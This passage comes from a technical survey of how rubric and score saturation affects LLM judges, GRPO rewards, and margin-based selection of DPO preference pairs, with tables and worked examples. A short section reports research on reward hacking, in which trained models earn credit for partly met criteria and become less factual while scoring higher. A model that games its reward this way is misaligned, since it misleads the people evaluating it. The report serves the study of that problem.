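| Refined with four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Refined with four great, diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The agreement figures count ties as errors, so breaking ties at random would also have raised them. The training results are better evidence that the new criteria captured something useful. GPT-4.1 both wrote the checklists and judged the win rates, but the score also rose on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by medical experts.

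Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, made the search more systematic. Their method splits any criterion that more than two of eight sample responses meet. It discards new criteria that overlap with existing ones or that favour a response from Llama3-8B over one from the stronger GPT-4o. The average checklist grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

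GPT-4o judged 350 difficult pairs from JudgeBench with and without the checklists. Without a checklist, it picked the better response 55.6% of the time. A checklist written from the prompt alone lowered this to 42.9%, so prompt-specific criteria can make a judge less accurate. Writing the checklist after seeing sample responses raised accuracy to 66.8%, the *Chasing the Tail* method reached 67.6%, and the full splitting method reached 73.3%. When Llama3.1-8B replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as the source of half the sample responses, the full method reached only 60.3%, which supports comparing strong responses.

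The filter against criteria that favour the weaker model can also remove valid criteria. If GPT-4o makes a mistake that Llama3-8B avoids, the method will treat a criterion that catches the mistake as misaligned and discard it.

### When a whole group gets the same score

Many recent projects use rubric scores directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. A common method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt, the model being trained writes several responses, and GRPO converts each reward R into a relative advantage:

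advantage = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation + a tiny constant).

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If every response to a prompt gets the same reward, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero. The rewards then provide no direction for training on that prompt.

If the four museum responses formed such a group, with coherence as the only reward, the advantages would be as follows:

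| Case | Scores of A, B, C, D | Advantages of A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Stricter top description | 4, 4, 5, 4 | −0.58, −0.58, +1.73, −0.58 |
| Original rubric, but the judge mistakenly gives B a 4 | 5, 4, 5, 5 | +0.58, −1.73, +0.58, +0.58 |
| Original rubric, but B contradicts itself and gets a 1 | 5, 1, 5, 5 | +0.58, −1.73, +0.58, +0.58 |

The last two rows have the same advantages because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A one-point error by the judge therefore counts against B as much as a serious contradiction would. This makes occasional scoring errors especially harmful on a saturated dimension, where the scores in most groups differ by at most one point. Some variants of GRPO leave out the division.

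When a rubric has several dimensions, a saturated dimension adds the same amount to every reward and cancels out, as it does in a preference pair. The group still has nonzero advantages if another dimension varies.

Even detailed rubrics often give every response to a prompt the same reward. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with eight responses per prompt and a small Qwen3 judge. In 24.5% of 32,653 groups, all eight responses got the same reward. Of those groups, 95.5% had every reward at 0.8 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 2.2% had every reward at 0.2 or lower, so few of the ties came from tasks that the model could not do.

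Developers often discard such groups and may sample other prompts to replace them. This saves computation and fills the training batch with groups that have a usable signal, but the model learns nothing from the discarded responses, even if some were clearly better than others.

Chen and colleagues discarded groups with nearly equal rewards as well as those with exact ties. Their model averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 70.8 when they kept every group. A version that removed only exact ties scored 70.9, but it also lacked other parts of the method. Since exact ties have zero advantages, much of the benefit may have come from removing groups whose small reward differences GRPO would have magnified.

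Their method also tries to identify why a group of responses tied. If the responses are similar in both wording and meaning, it treats the tie as genuine. Otherwise, it attributes the tie to the rubric and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as a pair for training the model that writes rubrics. This test can misclassify paraphrases such as A and B, which have the same content. If their wording differs enough, it would attribute their tie to the rubric. For an exact tie, a fixed rule picks the supposedly better response, so the rubric-writing model can learn to favour an arbitrary one. About 5% of the stored pairs analysed had almost no difference in score.

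### Splitting and replacing saturated criteria

*RuACT* (2026) measures saturation one criterion at a time. It checked 122,768 pairs of a prompt and a yes-or-no criterion while training Qwen3-4B on medical questions. All eight responses met the criterion in 35.7% of pairs, and none did in 25.2%. A separate LLM judge then scored responses on a sample of the saturated criteria using a continuous scale, and the scores differed in 71% of cases. Any difference counted, however small, so judging noise could account for part of this figure.

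The *RuACT* method splits a saturated criterion into narrower "child" criteria and keeps only those that some responses meet and others don't. The original criterion keeps half its weight and the children share the other half, so the requirement as a whole counts no more than before. Of 93,523 proposed children, 64.1% didn't help because either all eight responses met them or none did.

To check whether the new differences reflected quality, the experimenters compared the resulting rewards with another judge's blind assessments:

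| Criteria used | Pairs with different rewards | Agreement with the blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original criteria only | 65.9% | 57.7% |
| With child criteria | 88.9% | 60.8% |
| With shuffled child criteria | 90.4% | 53.6% |

Ties count as half in the agreement figures, so breaking them at random would not change agreement on average. The child criteria separated another 23% of pairs but raised agreement by only 3 points. If the order of all other pairs stayed the same, about 63% of the new distinctions were right. The shuffled criteria separated even more pairs but lowered agreement.

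In one of the experiment's examples, splitting a criterion mostly turned small variations in wording into large differences in reward. The question was which muscles are involved in breathing out, and all eight responses explained that the abdominal muscles increase pressure. The child criteria covered three individual muscles. One response, which stated that the obliques compress the abdominal cavity and that the transversus abdominis raises abdominal pressure, met all three criteria, while another with nearly identical statements met none.

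Even so, splitting alone raised the average on four benchmarks slightly, from 56.5% to 57.3%. The full method, which also teaches the model to meet criteria that every response failed, reached 59.1%. On the two medical benchmarks, discarding groups with constant rewards, which requires no new criteria, did better than splitting (47.8% against 47.1%).

In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) replace saturated criteria instead of splitting them. They trained Qwen3-4B to write video scripts. Whenever all eight scripts for a prompt got full marks on a criterion, GPT-5.4 could replace it with a new one, changing up to three criteria at a time.

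One replacement criterion closely resembles the stricter coherence rubric above. All eight scripts for a ghost story contained the required elements. The new criterion required the plot to explain the supernatural events. One script kept full marks because its ending accounted for the earlier clues. Another got zero because it presented the ghost as a fear of failure without explaining the events themselves.

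The wording of the replacements also mattered. Tian and colleagues compared criteria that reward a desired quality with criteria that give full marks when a particular flaw is absent:

| Rubric | Average script score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One fixed rubric for each type of video | 72.8 |
| Fixed rubrics written for each prompt | 72.0 |
| Prompt rubrics, with replacements about desired qualities | 74.0 |
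| Prompt rubrics, with both kinds of replacement | 74.6 |
| Prompt rubrics, with replacements about flaws | 75.8 |

The fixed prompt-specific rubrics did no better than the shared ones, so the gain came from revising the criteria during training. Flaw-based criteria probably help partly because they leave the writer free to fix the flaw in any way that works. In blind comparisons of 60 pairs of scripts, a majority of human raters preferred the script from the model trained with flaw-based replacements in 38 pairs and the one from the model trained with fixed prompt-specific rubrics in 13. GPT-5.4 both wrote the criteria and scored the scripts in the table, so the improvement could merely reflect its biases, but the human ratings make this less likely.

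New criteria can also become saturated. Tian and colleagues followed 846 replacement criteria into the second pass through the training data, by which point all eight scripts received full marks on 24.5% of them. A stricter rubric may therefore need repeated revision as the model improves.

### How detailed criteria go wrong

Models can learn to exploit the details that make a rubric more discriminating. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and science questions with one LLM judge, then checked its decisions against a panel of three stronger judges. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the medical criteria it newly credited early in training and 65% later. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

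In 36% of the cases where the judge wrongly gave credit, the response met only part of a criterion with several requirements. Stricter descriptions of the top score are especially at risk of this error because they often add a requirement. Splitting the criterion into separate ones would avoid the error but make it easier for responses to earn points for details.

A stronger judge does not fix a checklist that leaves out important qualities. Even with the stronger training judge, evaluators using the checklist preferred the trained model, while evaluators without it preferred the original. The trained model had improved mainly in completeness and in mentioning required items, but had become less factually correct, concise and relevant. Response D's shop-front colours are a smaller example of the same problem.

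Fixed weights may not help either, since they don't reflect how well a criterion separates current responses. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) instead uses an item response model and estimates each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its text.

### Learning a finer reward from rubric scores

Another approach keeps the rubric unchanged and trains a reward model on its scores, in the hope that the model will learn a finer scale. *LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) did this for Chinese legal writing because its rubrics often gave the same score to responses of different quality. It used three dimensions: style, legal elements such as facts and statutes, and the chain of reasoning.

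Five language models wrote candidate responses to each prompt. The team scored the responses and paired them in three ways: the best with the closest lower-scoring one, a high-scoring one with a medium one, and a medium one with a much weaker one. They then trained a separate Bradley-Terry reward model for each dimension, starting from Qwen3-8B. The next table compares these reward models with the rubrics and with Skywork-Reward-V2, a general-purpose reward model. The task was to pick the better of two texts for style, and a good response from five candidates for the other dimensions.

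| Dimension | Rubric | Model trained on rubric scores | Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 79.0 | 81.8 | 78.5 |
| Elements | 60.3 | 66.3 | 68.0 |
| Reasoning chain | 47.8 | 50.5 | 50.2 |

Cai and colleagues take these results as a sign that their models can distinguish responses that the rubrics score equally. Like the HelpSteer2 reward models, their models output decimal scores, which rarely tie but may not rank the responses correctly. The training data included no tied pairs, because one response in each pair had to have a higher rubric score.

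A reward model can still learn to distinguish some tied responses by extrapolating from differences the rubric did record. If better-connected reasoning often separates a 0.8 from a 1.0, the model may also give a higher reward to the better connected of two responses that both scored 1.0. But if a quality varies only among responses with the top score, the pairs contain no evidence about whether more of it is better or worse, and the model would have to rely on what it learned before this training.

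The table doesn't isolate the effect of tie-breaking. The style rubric calculates continuous distances from real court documents, so its scores should rarely tie, yet the trained model improved on it too. Skywork-Reward-V2, which wasn't trained on these rubric scores, matched or exceeded most of the gain on the other two dimensions. General knowledge and the averaging-out of errors in individual scores could explain much of the improvement. *LexReward* doesn't include a direct test in its main experiments, which would have lawyers compare responses with equal rubric scores and measure how often the reward model's preferences match theirs.

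### Requirements that should stay met

Some ties are correct, and a rubric should preserve them. For example, two responses whose directions contain no contradictions should tie on a criterion that checks for contradictions. In *RuACT*, the separate judge found differences between responses on 71% of saturated criteria and none on the other 29%. Forcing a criterion in the second group to vary would replace a correct tie with a preference for something else. Under GRPO, it would also give some fully satisfactory responses negative advantages.

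Shen and colleagues justify splitting by arguing that distinct responses must differ in some respect. A and B do differ, but only in wording, and no reader would benefit from a criterion that separated them. *EvoRubric* (2026) notes that a valid criterion can stop being informative once every response meets it, and that a criterion that separates responses can rest on an unsupported requirement.

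Dropping a satisfied criterion carries a different risk, because the model could start violating it again without losing reward. Tian and colleagues found that their scripts still largely met the earlier requirements after those were replaced, but that might not hold for a safety rule that conflicts with being helpful. *RuACT* keeps the original criterion at half weight, and *MetaRubric* (2026) also preserves the initial requirements when it revises criteria. A pass/fail gate can also enforce a requirement without using it to rank good responses.

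A stricter rubric is therefore justified only if there is evidence that the tied responses differ in a way that matters. In mathematics, correct answers can provide this evidence. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) rewards the rubric writer only for criteria that vary between responses and correlate with correct final answers. Coherence has no correct answer to check against, so a developer would need readers to compare some of the tied responses before deciding whether to rewrite the description of the top score.

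## Choosing training pairs by score margin

Developers rarely train on every possible pair. Many discard pairs with small score margins, because a small margin is more likely to be a judging error and DPO treats every label as certain. On a saturated dimension, this rule also removes pairs of good responses that differ in quality, because the ceiling keeps their margins small.

### How a cut-off selects pairs

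Developers usually score each response on several dimensions, average those scores and form pairs of responses, as for UltraFeedback. They then keep only the pairs whose score margin meets a fixed minimum, the margin cut-off.

Suppose that a judge gives four responses these scores:

| Response | Instruction following | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |
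| F | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.75 |
| G | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.50 |
| H | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.25 |

F and G differ by one point on truthfulness and tie on the other three dimensions, so their margin is only 0.25. A cut-off of 0.5 removes this pair and the pair of E and F. A cut-off of 1.0 leaves three pairs, and H is the rejected response in all of them. Training on those pairs would teach the model to avoid responses like H, but not how to rank E, F and G.

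With four equally weighted dimensions, passing a cut-off of c requires a net lead of 4c points across the dimensions. If three dimensions tie, the fourth has to supply the whole lead. That means a 2-point difference for a cut-off of 0.5, and a 5 against a 1 for a cut-off of 1.0, which is the highest cut-off that a difference on a single dimension can pass.

Because the averages move in steps of 0.25, cut-offs of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 keep exactly the same pairs, so testing more than one of them is redundant. But changing "at least 0.5" to "more than 0.5" removes every pair with a margin of exactly 0.5. Probability-weighted scores don't have these steps, but their margins still shrink near the ceiling.

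One alternative is to apply the cut-off to the largest gap on any single dimension, which Kim and Lee used to sort pairs. F and G would then have a margin of 1 and stay in the dataset, but so would pairs that differ only because the judge made one mistake. Averaging reduces the effect of such mistakes. If all four scores have independent errors of the same typical size, the error in their average is half as large. But averaging also shrinks a difference on one dimension to a quarter of its size, which makes it harder to tell from noise. If the three tied dimensions are so saturated that the judge almost always gives them a 5, they add almost no error. The margin of 0.25 is then about as trustworthy as the one-point gap it came from, but a fixed cut-off of 0.5 still discards the pair.

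### One number, two scales

In UltraFeedback, the margin can come from the average scores, where the maximum is 4, or from the overall 1-to-10 scores, where it is 9. A cut-off of 1.0 is much stricter for the average scores than for the overall scores.

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) state in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* that their cut-offs apply to average scores. For an ordinary DPO run, the chosen response had to average 5 and the rejected response had to average at least two points lower. A response that scored 1 on truthfulness and 5 on everything else would average 4.0, which is too high for it to be used as a rejected response.

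The scale is less clear in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Their histogram puts about half of UltraFeedback's roughly 61,000 pairs below a margin of 1.0, but in a later experiment they count 18,653 pairs (about 31%) below 1.0 and 30,653 (half) below 1.5. They also call 0.5 the minimum margin, although averages of four whole numbers can differ by 0.25. If the scores moved in half-point steps, "below 1.5" would mean "1.0 or less", so the histogram and the counts would roughly agree, and all the pairs below 0.5 would be exact ties. Half-point steps would fit the overall scores better than the averages.

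Even on a known scale, a cut-off chosen for one dataset may not suit another. *ξ-DPO* (2026), which puts a margin inside the training loss, needed a margin of 0.45 to cover 99.9% of pairs in one dataset and 0.90 to cover the same share in another.

### Whether small margins harm training

To test the effect of small margins directly, Pang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback into three groups by margin, drew 5,000 pairs from each and trained LLaMA-3-8B on each set separately with DPO. The smaller the margins, the worse the model did on AlpacaEval 2, in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

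One suspected problem is likelihood displacement. The DPO loss depends on how the probabilities of the two responses change relative to each other, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one loses probability faster. If the two responses are nearly alike, lowering the probability of one tends to lower the other's too.

Since the three groups were equally large, the experiment shows that a small-margin pair is worth less than a large-margin pair. It doesn't show that a dataset improves when the small-margin pairs are removed. Pang and colleagues in fact kept them. Their method, MixDPO, applies DPO to the other pairs in order from the largest margin to the smallest. It then uses supervised fine-tuning on the 7,387 pairs below 0.5, training the model to reproduce the chosen response and ignoring the rejected one. They also tried higher cut-offs:

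| Training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length | Unadjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| MixDPO, cut-off 0.5 | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| MixDPO, cut-off 1.0 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| MixDPO, cut-off 1.5 | 3.8% | 2.6% |

At 1.5, half of the pairs are no longer used to train the model on comparisons, and the adjusted win rate returns to its starting value. The gain at 0.5 also didn't appear on every benchmark. On Arena-Hard, MixDPO won 16.6% of comparisons, while plain DPO won 20.4%.

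The method depends heavily on which pairs get which treatment. When the team used the next tenth of pairs instead of the tenth with the smallest margins, the adjusted win rate dropped to 8.7%, below that of plain DPO. This would make sense if the 7,387 pairs were ties. A tied pair has no supported preference for DPO to learn, but its chosen response can still be a good example to imitate.

They also ran a test directly relevant to saturation, using DPO on 2,000 pairs in which both responses had the same score, once with high-scoring pairs and once with low-scoring ones. LLaMA-3-8B reached an adjusted win rate of 2.7% with the high-scoring ties and 2.9% with the low-scoring ones, both below its starting point. Mistral-7B improved from 2.4% to 4.2% with the high-scoring ties and 3.3% with the low-scoring ones. These differences are too small to mean much, given standard errors of around one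 point in the main experiments. High scores at least didn't make up for the lack of a score difference within pairs.

A small difference isn't harmful in itself, though. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started with a small Llama model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After DPO on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two, the average rose to 81.1. When both responses had three, it rose only to 6.1. The one-heading margin had such a large effect because headings can be counted without error and every label favored the response with more of them. A quarter-point lead in an LLM judge's average is measured with error, and labels based on such leads aren't as consistent.

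### Useful pairs near the top of the scale

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that moderate score margins worked better for training than the largest ones, even though the largest are the most reliable. The researchers had Llama-3.1-70B score responses from 17 open models on a scale from 0 to 9, then used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on differently selected pairs. On the average of their benchmarks, training on margins of 2 or 3 scored 1.29 points higher than training on margins of 1, and 5.42 points higher than training on margins of 4 or more.

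The absolute scores mattered more. With the distribution of margins held equal, training on pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or more gave results 9.35 points higher than training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. The effects were smaller when He and colleagues added their rules one at a time to a single dataset of 14,000 pairs, but absolute scores still mattered more. Requiring moderate margins added 0.45 points, and requiring high scores as well added another 1.36.

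The most useful pairs in this experiment had a strong chosen response and a moderately weaker rejected one. Such pairs are hard to find on a saturated scale. Scores in *AIR* were not saturated, since even the best model in the pool averaged only 7.13 out of 9. A margin of 2 or 3 is between 22% and 33% of that scale's range. The same share of UltraFeedback's range is 0.89 to 1.33, and the only possible margins in that interval are 1.0 and 1.25. If the chosen response scores 5 on all four dimensions and the rejected one matches it on three, the rejected response needs a 1 on the fourth to reach a margin of 1.0, and 1.25 is impossible. A developer who copies the margin from *AIR* therefore gets rejected responses with a serious failure, while requiring both responses to be good produces margins below most cut-offs.

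*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* gives a further reason not to discard such prompts. It grouped the third of UltraFeedback's prompts whose four responses varied most in score, and split the rest into a high-average and a low-average third. It then trained LLaMA-3-8B on each third with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. When responses were scored by similarity to a GPT-4o answer, the high-average third gave a 25.2% win rate on AlpacaEval, compared with 4.2% for the high-variance third and 17.5% for the full dataset. When GPT-4's original ratings were used instead, the high-average third still won, by 16.3% to 5.0%. With Mistral-7B and DPO, the high-average third was ahead on two benchmarks but slightly behind on AlpacaEval.

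These results are about the variance in ratings among four responses, not the margin of the pair used in training, and a prompt with low variance can still have a pair with a usable margin. The preference labels also came from the original dataset, so some of them may reflect differences that don't show up in the four ratings.

### Selecting for large gaps

Geng and colleagues' delta learning hypothesis is that a model can learn from a preference pair even if neither response is better than what it already writes, provided that one is better than the other in some informative way. They built 21 datasets from seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, always treating the larger model's response as chosen, and had GPT-4o score a sample of each model's responses from 1 to 5. The trained model's results improved as the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55, then levelled off.

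This 0.55 is an average over a dataset, not a cut-off for single pairs. In the study's best dataset, which paired the 3-billion-parameter model with the 1.5-billion one, GPT-4o agreed with only 80.5% of the labels. Relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o's preferences didn't raise the average over 11 benchmarks, which was 63.4 before and 62.9 afterwards. The preferred response was the better one in enough pairs for training to work without removing the others.

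The same dataset seems to contradict *AIR* on absolute quality. Its chosen responses averaged 3.98, compared with 4.44 in the original Tülu 3 data, yet the two datasets trained equally good models. Geng and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen responses mattered little once it reached the level of the model being trained, which may explain the disagreement. Both teams trained the same Tülu 3 model, whose own responses averaged 6.69 in *AIR*. The chosen responses in *AIR*'s low-scoring group scored 6 or below, so they were mostly worse than what the model could already write.

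Two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. Both used the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model for the chosen responses and one of the next two sizes down, 32 or 14 billion, for the rejected ones. All three models were much stronger than the one being trained. The probabilities of both responses fell during training, and Geng and colleagues suggest that the model was learning to avoid good behaviour. These two datasets most resemble a saturated dataset, in which a very good response is paired with one that is nearly as good.

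Melikidze and colleagues built the search for large gaps into ActiveUltraFeedback. For each prompt, a reward model predicts a range of plausible rewards for all 30 candidate responses, and only the two selected responses go to the judge. One of their selection rules, DRTS, draws a random value from each range and takes the highest response, then draws again and takes the lowest. Another, DeltaUCB, takes the pair with the largest gap under the most optimistic reading of the ranges. They compared these with simpler rules and with two older ones, DTS and MaxMinLCB, that look for the best responses. The gains are improvements over the starting model, on scales from 0 to 1:

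| Selection rule | Mean chosen score | Mean rejected score | Gap | Gain after DPO, four benchmarks | Reward model's gain, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.18 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DTS | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.27 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Random pair | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.96 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B | 4.55 | 2.92 | 1.63 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 2.59 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
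| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 2.78 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Highest over lowest of all 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | 3.32 | 0.111 | 0.318 |

Pairs of two excellent responses did worse than random pairs. AlpacaEval 2 dominates the average, but the order is similar without it, with gains of 0.083 for DRTS, 0.036 for random pairs and 0.019 for DTS. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB beat those trained on 60,000 random pairs. After DPO, the benefit of a larger gap also levelled off at about 1.6.

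These results are hard to reconcile with *AIR*, where pairs with the largest margins did worst with the same starting model. Differences between the candidate pools may explain part of the discrepancy. ActiveUltraFeedback's pool included models with up to 671 billion parameters, so even the pairs with the largest margins had an almost perfect chosen response. *AIR* used older and mostly smaller models, and half of the responses it scored for each prompt came from the model being trained.

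The training method also matters. Melikidze and colleagues found that random pairs and DTS did much better with SimPO or IPO than with DPO, though only with a lot of data. The strongest evidence for high-average, low-variance prompts also came from SimPO. Pairs near the ceiling may therefore do poorly partly because of DPO.

### Selecting by difficulty

A developer can also select pairs by how hard they are for the model instead of by the judge's margin. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, split a dataset in half, trained a model on one half with DPO and measured its loss on each pair in the other half. They then swapped the halves, repeated the process three times with new splits and averaged each pair's losses. A high loss means that the model fails to predict the pair's label from the rest of the data. Training only on the easier half of UltraFeedback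 raised AlpacaEval 2 win rates by 9–16% over ordinary DPO.

The best share of pairs to keep depended on the model. On a smaller dataset, it rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model. Gao and colleagues conclude that some pairs are too subtle for a small model to learn from.

To check whether the hard pairs were mislabelled, they reversed the labels of the hardest 40%. This didn't help, so they infer that wrong labels weren't the main problem. But the test can't rule out arbitrary labels. If a ceiling produced ties that the dataset's builders had to break at random, about half of those labels are wrong both before and after the reversal.

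*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends nearly the opposite. It favors pairs whose two responses have similar implied rewards under the model, the β log(p/p₀) terms in the DPO loss, because these pairs change the model most. The strength of the update is proportional to σ(−d), where d is the chosen response's implied reward minus the rejected one's. σ(−d) is 0.5 when d is 0 and only 0.05 when d is 3. But a strong update helps only if the label is right, which the formula doesn't measure.

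Difficulty can distinguish between pairs with the same score margin, which is useful on a saturated dimension, but it can't tell a subtle, real preference from an arbitrary one. The gains are also inconsistent. When Pang and colleagues ran the method with LLaMA-3-8B on UltraFeedback, it raised the unadjusted win rate from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-adjusted rate fell from 9.4% to 8.9%.

### What a high cut-off leaves out

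A high cut-off removes pairs in which both responses are good. If no average can exceed 5, a cut-off of c keeps only pairs whose rejected response scores 5 − c or less. At 2.0, every rejected response averages 3 or below, so prompts that every model answered well drop out of the dataset. The remaining pairs mostly contrast a good response with a plainly poor one, and a model that no longer makes such obvious mistakes has little to learn from them.

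*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report of an open multimodal model, describes an extreme case. The developers paired the best and worst responses from a pool of very unequal models, which produced 245,898 pairs. The chosen response scored 4.9 or more in 86.5% of them, and the rejected one scored below 2 in 96.7%. The mean margin was 3.77 out of a possible 4, so the margins are also close to their ceiling. A minimum margin of 2.0 would remove only 2.1% of the pairs, and no cut-off could restore comparisons between two good responses.

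Strict selection can also change where the chosen responses come from. Tsai and colleagues repeatedly sampled responses from the model being trained and had an LLM rate them together with an answer from a stronger teacher model. Raising the cut-off from 1 to 5 reduced the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815 and made the teacher's answer the chosen one more often. The length-adjusted win rate varied by at most 2.4 points across the range. This suggests that most of the discarded pairs contributed little to performance on this benchmark, but they ran each setting only once, so the result doesn't identify a best cut-off.

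When one source supplies most of the chosen responses, a model can learn to recognise the source instead of quality. *AIR* tested this. When the chosen and rejected responses both came from a mix of sources, the model averaged 29.4 on three benchmarks. When its own responses were always chosen and other models' always rejected, the average fell to 23.4, and with the roles reversed it was 15.9. In ActiveUltraFeedback, the fixed pairing of two Qwen models gave the best result after DPO but by far the worst reward model, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety.

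Large observed margins are also, on average, larger than the true differences in quality, because selecting for them favours pairs in which scoring errors widened the gap. If a judge mistakenly gives an excellent response a 1, a rule that takes the lowest of 30 scores will almost certainly pick that response and label it as rejected, while random pairing may never use it.

The minimum score margin for a training pair can depend on the scores themselves. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which trained small models to read text from images, required a margin of at least 200 points whenever either response scored 900 or more. That guards against doubtful labels among strong responses. On a saturated scale, margins near the top are compressed, so a developer might instead need a lower cut-off there, provided that repeated ratings support it.

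### Setting a cut-off

Rating the same responses repeatedly shows how large a score margin must be for another rating to be likely to give the same order. Suppose the random error in a response's average score has a standard deviation of 0.2. The error in the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of 0.28. Ignoring rounding, the judge would order two responses correctly 81% of the time if their true margin is 0.25, and 96% of the time if it is 0.5. Averaging four independent ratings of each response would raise the 81% to 96%.

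In practice, averaging may not improve the training data. In *AIR*, the mean of five sampled scores led to results 1.9 points lower than a single score generated without random sampling. Repeated ratings are still useful for choosing the cut-off, which a developer could do as follows:

1. **Rate a sample repeatedly.** Take a few hundred prompts, including many on which every response scored well. Rate each response at least four times, with differently worded instructions and preferably a second judge, since identical calls repeat the same mistakes.
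2. **Check the winners.** Divide the ratings into two sets. For each margin in the first set, count how often the second set has the same winner, with ties as half. Using separate ratings avoids the bias towards margins that errors have widened.
3. **Look at the top separately.** Repeat the count for pairs in which both responses average, say, 4.5 or more. Find the smallest margin that meets a chosen standard, such as 80% agreement, there and in the rest of the data. If no margin near the top meets it, these scores can't order the best responses, and no cut-off will change that.
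4. **List the cut-offs that differ.** With whole-number scores on four dimensions, these are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and so on. For each, record how many pairs remain, the average rejected score and which kinds of prompt disappear.
5. **Train small models on each selection.** Use equal numbers of pairs in one set of runs, to compare the value of a typical pair, and all the remaining pairs in another, to see whether discarding the rest pays. Repeat the runs with different random seeds. Melikidze and colleagues, for example, disregard differences below 0.008 in their benchmark average.
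6. **Compare the models on held-out data.** Include pairs of strong responses that people have compared directly, because a benchmark full of easy contrasts will favour a high cut-off. Choose the lowest cut-off whose result is within the noise of the best one, then measure the final model on a test that played no part in the choice. Gao and colleagues suggest tuning the share of pairs to keep on AlpacaEval 2, which is also one of their main tests, so their reported gain there may be somewhat optimistic.

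## How coarse scores create and hide label noise

Label noise means errors in a dataset's record of which response was preferred, or by how much. A margin cut-off is one defence against it, but whether a defence works depends on where the errors come from. Some come from the judge, whose scores vary at random from one occasion to the next and can also be systematically biased, for example towards long responses. Others come from the scale and from how developers turn scores into pairs. Rounding gives the same score to responses that the judge found different, and a tie-breaking rule picks a winner when the scores are equal.

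### From two ratings to a wrong label

In an invented example, response A has a latent quality of 5.4 and response B has 4.9, so A is better. The judge's impression of each response is its latent quality plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The judge rounds this impression to a whole number, and the highest available score is 5, so any impression of 4.5 or more becomes a 5. A gets a 5 in 96% of ratings and B in 79%, so they tie at the top in 76% of comparisons. The next table separates the effects of rounding and the ceiling:

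| Recorded scores | A higher | Tie | B higher | Wrong labels if ties are random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact impressions | 76% | 0% | 24% | 24% |
| Whole numbers without a maximum | 49% | 42% | 9% | 30% |
| Whole numbers up to 5 | 20% | 77% | 3% | 41% |

Rounding alone raises the share of wrong labels from 24% to 30%, and the ceiling raises it to 41%. The ceiling makes outright reversals rarer, but it mainly produces ties, which become wrong labels when a developer forces a winner. Dropping the ties instead lowers the share of wrong labels to 12% but leaves fewer than a quarter of the comparisons.

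A perfectly consistent judge would do worse here, because both responses would always get a 5 and random tie-breaking would make half of the labels wrong. Random error helps because it pushes B below 4.5 more often than it does A. Averaging four independent ratings per response makes use of this difference and would leave about 25% of the labels wrong, roughly as many as with one exact impression. Averaging four exact impressions would lower the share to 8%.

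Averaging doesn't remove bias. Suppose the judge overrates B by 0.6 because B is longer, which makes B seem slightly better than A. Comparing single exact impressions would then give the wrong order 56% of the time, and comparing averages of 25 impressions would do so 76% of the time. On the five-point scale, the two responses would tie at the top in 94% of comparisons, so the bias would be hard to notice.

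The ceiling also hides random error. Two judges with the errors described above would give A the same score 93% of the time. They would agree on a response with a latent quality of 3.0 only 52% of the time, although their impressions of both responses are equally accurate.

Tie-breaking can also add bias. If a program breaks ties by keeping the first response in a list, and one model's responses always come first, every tie favours that model.

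### What wrong labels do to the learned reward

Researchers often describe label noise with a single flip rate, e. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each pair has the same probability e of having its chosen and rejected responses swapped. If p is the probability of preferring A without these flips, the dataset records A as chosen with probability (1 − e)p + e(1 − p), or

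observed preference = e + (1 − 2e)p.

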